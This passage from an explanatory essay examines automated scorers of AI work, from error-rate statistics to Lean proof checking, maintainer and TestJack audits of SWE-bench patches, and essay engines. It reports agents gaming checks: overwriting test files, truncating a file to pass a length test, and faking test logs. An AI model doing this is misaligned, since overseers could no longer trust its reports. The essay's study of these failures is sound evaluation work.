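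The benefit is larger over long use. A scorer with no defects will never accept wrong work, however often developers use it, so if we are 90% confident that a scorer has no defects, the chance of no wrong acceptance stays at 90% or more. That 90% comes from the argument about the scorer, not from the tests. Conservative inference shows exactly which belief a claim depends on, but someone still has to defend that belief, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that beliefs this strong need a scientific foundation.

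### Whether the rate survives selection and training

Each retry gives a scorer another chance to accept wrong work, and training a system on the scorer's verdicts raises b, the probability that the scorer accepts a given wrong attempt. To keep the chance of a wrong acceptance below 1% over 50 attempts at an impossible task, b has to be about 0.0002 or lower. To demonstrate that, the scorer must catch about 15,000 planted errors without missing one, even if the system never learns from its failures.

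An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by measuring b on the final system's output and keeping those verdicts out of development. A proof checker without defects would meet the premise because it would have no wrong acceptances to exploit. Training could still exploit a badly written theorem, but that would be a failure of coverage.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A wrong result gets through only if the producer makes a mistake and the scorer misses it. If the producer misunderstands a requirement in 10% of tasks and the scorer independently misses that requirement in 10%, a wrong result passes in 1% of tasks. If the same misunderstanding causes both errors, a wrong result passes in 10% of tasks.

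Independence matters far more at low error rates. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that control a system by majority vote, each failing once in a million runs. If they run once a second and fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

This majority-vote method is called N-version programming. Some of its supporters also proposed using two versions to test each other, treating an output as correct whenever both agree. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the underlying assumption that versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.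 Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these inputs eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 inputs with joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations.

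About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson didn't blame such faults on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

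Knight and Leveson had studied only one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and they didn't claim that using several versions is never worthwhile. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Joint failures can also be expected even if the programmers never share an idea because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose no program fails on the easy half of the inputs, and each program fails on 20% of the hard half. Each program then fails on 10% of all inputs, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 1%. But if failures are independent only within the hard half, both programs fail on 20% × 20% = 4% of that half, or 2% of all inputs.

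In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They asked 23 models in five harnesses to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-test screening, but 21 of those 48 later failed on at least one of a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of computing the circle that runs through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

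Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, and 81 of these pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, also find clear evidence that using different versions increases reliability to some extent. The drop in mean failures exaggerates the benefit, though, because one very poor program caused 56% of all the failures, and two sound programs can always outvote a poor one. The majority is still wrong when two of the three programs share a fault.

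### Shared errors among language models

Developers often ask one language model to check another, which assumes the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether models came from the same company. When one model's answers served as the answer key, that model overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

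Taking a vote among more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote.

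In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They calculated how much majority voting would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, then measured the actual improvement.

| Programs that vote | Share of the possible gain, 3 programs | Share of the possible gain, 5 programs |
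|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |

Programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and the gap between same-model and mixed pairs roughly doubled on those cases. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The results may not apply to easy or very hard tasks, because Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that most of the programs solved or that most could barely attempt.

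### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Coding agents often write their own tests, and a model that misreads a requirement can easily make the same mistake in its code and its tests. If it applies the rule that no century year is a leap year, its function will return false for 2000 and its test will expect false. The test then passes the wrong function and would reject a correct one. The studies above don't show how often a model's tests share the faults of its code, because they compare programs with other programs and answers with other answers.

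Starting a new session to write the tests probably isn't enough, because the programs that Nogueira and colleagues compared also came from separate requests. Edge cases are a particular concern because they most need tests, and programs from the same model failed together most often on them. Using another model should help somewhat, though different models also share many errors.

Self-written tests can still catch slips, such as a minus sign where the model intended a plus. To catch misunderstandings, tests should take their expected values from another source, such as the calendar rule itself or an older program that people already trust.

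A second checker can also help if it is simple enough that it may have no defects. Suppose the first scorer accepts 2% of wrong work, and there is a 5% chance that the second checker has any defect. Whether it has a defect doesn't vary from one piece of work to the next, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The chance that both accept a given piece of wrong work is then at most 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. This reasoning doesn't work for an LLM judge, because nobody expects one to be free of errors.

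Independent errors don't help if the producer can alter the scorer, as agents could in SWE-Lancer by overwriting the test files. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping a copy of the scorer where the producer can't access it and running that copy on a separate machine. The harness should also collect the evidence itself, because an agent that writes its own test log can report tests it never ran.

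### What a wrong acceptance costs

A wrong acceptance may go unnoticed for a long time, since it looks the same as any other pass. Developers can limit the damage by releasing accepted work in stages and keeping the previous version. Suppose a bad patch costs $100 if developers find it on the first day and $10,000 otherwise. If they find 95% of bad patches on the first day, the average cost per bad patch is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = $595.

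Some results can't be undone, such as a leak of private data or a payment to a criminal. Harm can also accumulate, because a defect in a scorer may let the same error through in a thousand tasks before anyone notices. Even very small risks add up with enough use. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

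### Keeping the scorer under review

A scorer can be the only check on each result even if people have to keep checking the scorer itself. Testing it every month takes much less work than reading everything it passes, and no individual result has to wait for a person.

The scorer also needs new tests after each repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that most models of software reliability assume perfect fixes. Test results from before a repair are therefore evidence about an earlier version of the scorer. By rescoring the saved work they use to detect drift, evaluators can see whether the repair changed any known verdicts, but they also need to examine recent work, which may contain new kinds of error.

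### When review is worth its cost

Whether to add human review depends on four quantities. Let w be the share of passes that are wrong, r the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, L the loss from a wrong acceptance and c the cost of reviewing one result. On average, a review prevents a loss of r × w × L, so it pays when

r × w × L > c

With r = 0.6, w = 0.05 and c = $50, review prevents an average loss of $30 per result if L is $1,000, which is less than the review costs. If L is $10,000, it prevents an average loss of $300 and is clearly worthwhile. Review breaks even at L = $1,667.

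The decision depends on how much of the work is correct to begin with, because w does. The next table uses the scorer that accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of wrong work, with the same r and c.

| Attempts that are correct | Passes that are wrong (w) | Review pays if a wrong acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | about $100 |
| 10% | 33% | $250 |
| 50% | 5.3% | about $1,600 |
| 90% | 0.6% | about $13,600 |

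A developer could therefore reasonably review every output from a weak system and none from a strong one, even with the same scorer and the same potential loss. This assumes that b stays at 5% for the strong system, but its mistakes may be harder to detect.

Reviewers also make mistakes, as the developers in Jahangirova and colleagues' study did when they judged assertions. r must be estimated from errors that the scorer missed, because a reviewer may catch 90% of all errors but few of these. Reviewers sometimes reject correct work too. If 95% of passes are correct, reviewers reject 5% of those, and each rejection costs $200 in rework, this adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 200 = $9.50 to the average cost of a review.

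A scorer should therefore be compared with the review that would actually take place, not with perfect review. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons also fail. A person who catches 60% of errors accepts 40% of wrong work, while the scorer in the table accepts 5%. Replacing the scorer with this person would make the results worse, but using both could still improve them.

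The rule uses the average loss, which is reasonable if a developer can absorb the loss many times but a poor guide if a single wrong acceptance could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

### Reviewing a random sample

Developers who can't review every pass can review a random sample. If reviewers examine 300 passes and find no errors, then by the 3/n rule, the rate at which they would find errors is below 1%, with 95% confidence. That rate is r × w, where r is the share of wrong passes that reviewers catch and w is the true share of passes that are wrong. If r = 0.6, w could be as high as 1.7%.

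The decision rule uses only the product r × w, which the sample estimates directly. If that product is below 1% and a review costs $50, reviewing everything is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance costs more than $5,000. For 100,000 passes, reviewing the sample costs $15,000, while reviewing everything would cost $5 million.

A clean sample gives little information about rare, severe errors. Suppose one pass in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $10 million. A sample of 300 passes will contain no such error 97% of the time. But a full review would prevent an average loss of 0.6 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = $600 per pass, 12 times the cost of the review. The sample would need about 30,000 passes to have a 95% chance of including at least one such error.

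A better approach is to review all work that could do severe damage, such as changes to payments or data deletion, along with a random sample of the rest. Developers have to identify the dangerous work by what it affects, not by the scorer's verdict. They should draw the sample after the scorer finishes and not tell the producer which results they will review.

Spreading the sample over time also helps detect changes. Suppose reviewers examine ten passes a day, and a model update raises the share of wrong passes to 5%. With r = 0.6, they find an error in 3% of the passes they review, so they have a 95% chance of finding at least one within ten days. They can then search for the same fault in everything else the scorer has passed since the update.

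## Where scorers have stood alone: proofs, code, essays and research

Formal proof comes closest to meeting the six premises for using a scorer as the only check. A program can test every step of a proof, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Software tests, essay-scoring engines and measures of research leave more of the checking to people.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Suppose A and B are two claims, and someone wants to prove that "A and B" implies "B and A". The proof is a tiny program:

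`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The proof takes h, a proof of "A and B", and returns h.2, the proof of B, followed by h.1, the proof of A. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the final check, works out the type of each piece and confirms that the pair proves "B and A", which matches the statement. If the proof had returned h.1 first, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it.

Proofs of research theorems have far more steps, and search programs or language models write many of them. Nobody needs to trust these programs, because the kernel rechecks the finished proof. A bug in a search program normally causes the kernel to reject the proof rather than accept a false theorem. The kernel is small enough for an expert to read or rewrite from scratch. Mario Carneiro rewrote it in *Lean4Lean* (2024), a second checker that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

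Kernels have bugs. Sozeau and colleagues, in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), report an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a system trained on the kernel's verdicts might learn to exploit it. Checking the proof with a second kernel helps, because the same false proof would have to pass both.

Lean also has legitimate ways to skip a step. A user can add an axiom, leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or accept the result of compiled code that the kernel never checks. A command lists every axiom that a proof depends on, so a harness can reject proofs that skip a step in any of these ways.

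The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that isLeapYear is correct for century years that aren't leap years, but describes them as "multiples of 100 that are not multiples of 4". Every multiple of 100 is a multiple of 4, so there are no such years, and the theorem is true whatever the function does. The kernel therefore correctly accepts its proof.

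A person can catch this mistake by reading one line, without following the proof, which is the main practical advantage of formal proof. However, that line may rest on dozens of definitions that also need reading, and some of Lean's conventions surprise newcomers. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and most took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI described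 the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

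Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many an expert had properly read by then. If specialists had read 100, the share with problems would be 17% of those. Errors also aren't independent across papers. As the sign error shows, one mistake in a central argument can invalidate a whole family of related papers.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total. Lean's kernel would catch a mistake such as a sign error.

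A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. In September, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

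Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the kernel checked one and people have been reading the other. A mathematician who reuses a step from the paper elsewhere would be relying on something no scorer has verified.

People did more of this work for an earlier release of ten results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. Doing the same for 722 manuscripts is harder. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the October release has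 not endorsed the findings.

OpenAI keeps earlier versions public and records each correction, which makes a wrong result easier to undo. It was more cautious with a claim from late October about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding back the model's 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced the proof is correct.

### Patches that passed and that maintainers would refuse

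A bug report doesn't define success as precisely as a theorem does, and a project's maintainers care about more than whether a bug is fixed. In March 2026, METR published a study of how much this matters. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, written by five AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and the 31 that had failed were used to check for wrong rejections.

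The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would and didn't know who had written a patch. They could accept it or request changes, giving a reason for any request. METR asked them to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests, since the agents hadn't been told to write proper ones.

Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

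| What counts as success | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|
| The maintainer would accept the patch, relative to human patches | 24.2 points |
| The maintainer would accept the patch, without adjustment | 34.9 points |
| The maintainer rates the patch over 80% of the way to acceptable, without adjustment | 23.8 points |

The first two rows imply that maintainers accepted just under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The human baseline is the weakest number in the study because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. By a rough calculation, including it would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points, so the gap is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

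Some of the refused patches were ordinary wrong acceptances, because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

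METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without their usual automatic checks, and the issues were old enough that they might recognise the original fixes. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores from model to model, but the trend is not statistically significant when only models that were the best at their release are included. All five models are now old.

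The 31 patches that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. With one case in 27, the true rate could be as high as 17%, so this result is compatible with the higher figure from OpenAI's audit, which found flawed tests or descriptions in about 16% of the benchmark.

### Auditing each solution that passed

METR's method doesn't scale, because maintainers' time is scarce. TestJack, Yao and colleagues' audit of passing runs, uses AI agents that write tests instead. The agents work with three copies of the project: one with the solution under audit, one with the reference solution and one with no change. The unchanged copy shows which of the benchmark's tests pass without any solution, so passing those tests isn't evidence that the solution works.

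In one case, a task required compressed data to be smaller than a baseline. The agent's patch cut bytes off the end of the compressed file until it was small enough. This made the file invalid, but the official test only compared lengths.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
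| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon did worst, although their developers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak tests like those in SWE-bench, which are taken from old code changes. This is possibly because their tasks are longer, and the more requirements a task has, the easier it is for a test suite to leave some untested.

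On SWE-bench Verified, TestJack refuted only one pass in 13, whereas METR's maintainers rejected more than half. The audits covered different models, with TestJack using GPT-5.6 on this benchmark, but they also applied different standards. TestJack can refute a patch only with a failing test, so it accepts working code that a maintainer would find unreadable. Better tests would therefore close only part of the gap METR found.

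The cheaper version of TestJack found 72% of what the full audit found, but only 49% of its own refutations matched the full audit. On the three benchmarks where both versions ran, it rejected about 950 of the 1,666 passing runs that the full audit did not refute. If the full audit is taken as correct, the cheaper version accepts 43% of correct runs (a = 0.43) and 28% of incorrect ones (b = 0.28), which makes it a poor scorer. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous task descriptions. If they are right, some of these runs may have no correct verdict.

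Tests are a better basis for a port, where a program has to do the same as before in another language. The old program can serve as the reference for any input, whereas a bug report offers no such reference. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described relying heavily on tests when he ported Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, to Rust. Even in a port, identical behaviour doesn't show that people will be able to maintain the new code.

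### Essay engines and the standards for using them

Testing companies have used automated scorers on people's work for decades, and they developed standards for it long before anyone used a language model as a judge. The best known come from ETS, the company behind the GRE and TOEFL tests. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer set four numerical requirements for an engine:

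- Its scores must agree with human scores at a weighted κ and a correlation of at least 0.70.
- That agreement must be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- Its average score must be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.
- For each subgroup of test takers, the averages must be within 0.10 standard deviations.

The second requirement prevents an engine from passing merely because 0.70 is low for an easy task. The last two guard against the problem Dorner and colleagues described, in which a scorer agrees well with people but its average is wrong.

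None of the four ensures that an engine measures good writing. The features that ETS's engine, e-rater, uses include counts of errors in grammar, punctuation and usage, average word length, and the number and length of the sections it divides the essay into. It doesn't follow the argument, but in essays that people write unaided, these features correlate with good reasoning, so an engine can predict human scores from them.

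Some essays are too unusual for such predictions. Engines usually screen essays before scoring and flag those that are off topic, repetitive, memorised or of an odd length (Hao 2026, *AI-assisted Writing*). Texas, which introduced an engine for written answers in its state school tests in December 2023, planned to have people rescore about a quarter of the answers, and the engine was the only scorer for the rest. The rescored answers included those the engine scored with low confidence and those it didn't recognise, for instance because they contained a lot of slang or another language.

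England's exam regulator, Ofqual, doesn't allow AI to be the only way to decide a mark in the qualifications it regulates, because its rules require human judgement. Ofqual (2026) considers AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but sees promise in using it to check and train human markers. The regulator updated its policy in July 2026 but kept the same approach (BATOD, *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

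Ofqual requires a person's judgement in marking, so relying on an engine alone would break its rule even if the engine matched human marks perfectly. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual by Joanna Williamson (2026), argues that agreement with human marks isn't sufficient evidence of validity, and that an AI which marks alone needs stronger evidence than one which only checks human markers. Qualifications also depend on public trust, and students need to be able to challenge a mark and get a reason for it. Experts can explain an older engine's score by tracing it back to the engine's features, but a language model can't reliably explain its score and may give the same essay a different mark next time.

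She also thinks there are principled arguments for accepting automated marking under the right conditions, with evidence for each qualification. The American Center for Assessment (2026) requires scoring systems in live use to give the same score every time, to be validated against human ratings, and to run in a secure local environment. Most LLM judges that run on a provider's shared servers would fail the first and last requirements.

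### What happened when AI wrote the essays

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten language models each write 100 essays on each of two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters and e-rater both scored all 2,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 6. The human raters didn't know that any of the essays came from AI.

| Model | Average human score | Average e-rater score | Difference |
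|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | +0.79 |
| Llama 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

e-rater overrated all ten models. It gave every one of GPT-4o's essays a 5 or a 6, while the human raters gave 39% of them a 4 or less. The worst case is Llama 13B, an early model whose essays the raters mostly gave a 1 or a 2. e-rater scored them more than two points higher. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it squeezed a range of three points into little more than one.

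These errors are large by the standard of the 2012 requirements. Even if GRE scores had a standard deviation of a full point, the 0.65-point error on GPT-4o's essays would be more than six times the limit for a subgroup. Yet e-rater had agreed well with human scores on essays written by people. The raters noticed that the AI's nearly flawless language often carried little substance, but e-rater had no feature to detect this.

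Hao argues that this doesn't make e-rater flawed, because AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is fair as a description of e-rater's history, but it doesn't help a user who needs correct scores. The old evidence for e-rater still applies to supervised exams, where test takers can't use AI, but not to homework. Hao recommends screening for AI-written essays where the rules forbid them, and giving more weight to reasoning and evidence, which are harder for an engine to measure. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the error may be different now.

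### Research with and without a target

Research is the hardest of the four to score, because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on questions that human researchers had already investigated. The agents did the engineering, but those researchers rejected the results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have worked on a question for months may prefer their own approach. Still, a scorer that only checked whether the experiments ran could easily have passed this work.

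Anthropic's automated researchers, in work from August 2026, had a more definite task because Anthropic measured them on a set of failures chosen beforehand. The score therefore measures how well the agents dealt with those failures. But whoever chose the failures had already done part of the research by deciding which problems mattered and how to tell when one was solved. To learn whether the solutions work more widely, someone would have to test them on failures the agents didn't use in their search.

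One score was based on a target that a program could check repeatedly, and the other on a few experts' opinions of whether the work answered the question. An agent can do well on the first and badly on the second, so the two results are compatible.

The 722 manuscripts have the same gap. Lean is a strong check on whether a theorem has been proved, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is useful. OpenAI judged which results were significant enough to publish, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to tell how capable the model is. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised that nobody at OpenAI was likely to have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

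Readers also disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cite other mathematicians better than earlier AI work he had seen. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians want proofs partly for their ideas, and a proof assistant's kernel doesn't check whether readers can understand those ideas.

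### How the four cases compare

| | How much of the requirement a scorer can check | How the producer changed after people had tested the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Every step, once people have agreed on the statement | AI now writes both proofs and formal statements, faster than people can read them |
| Code | Behaviour that someone thought to test, but little of what makes code maintainable | Agents write the patches, and some exploit weak tests |
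| Essays | Features that usually accompany good writing | Students can get polished prose from AI |
| Research | Progress on a target that someone has already chosen | Agents can run many experiments, but deciding which results matter still takes experts |

Writing down more of the requirement clearly helps, but the essay engine e-rater shows that how the scorer checks it also matters. ETS tested e-rater far more thoroughly than most developers test an LLM judge, yet its scores were too high as soon as the writers changed. Good grammar had indicated good reasoning only because the same person produced both. The kernel checks the steps themselves instead of relying on such a link, so it makes no difference whether a student, a professor or a language model wrote them.

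Unit tests fall in between. Each one directly checks what a program does on a particular input. But developers also take a pass as evidence about inputs they didn't test, and the strength of that inference depends on who or what wrote the program. It is reasonable if a programmer was trying to solve the whole problem, but much weaker if an agent cut bytes off a file to pass a length check.

Developers who use an indirect scorer therefore need new human labels whenever the producer changes, and those labels may become harder to get. Joanna Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise as a risk if people mark less, which would leave exam boards with fewer experts who can tell when the engine has gone wrong.
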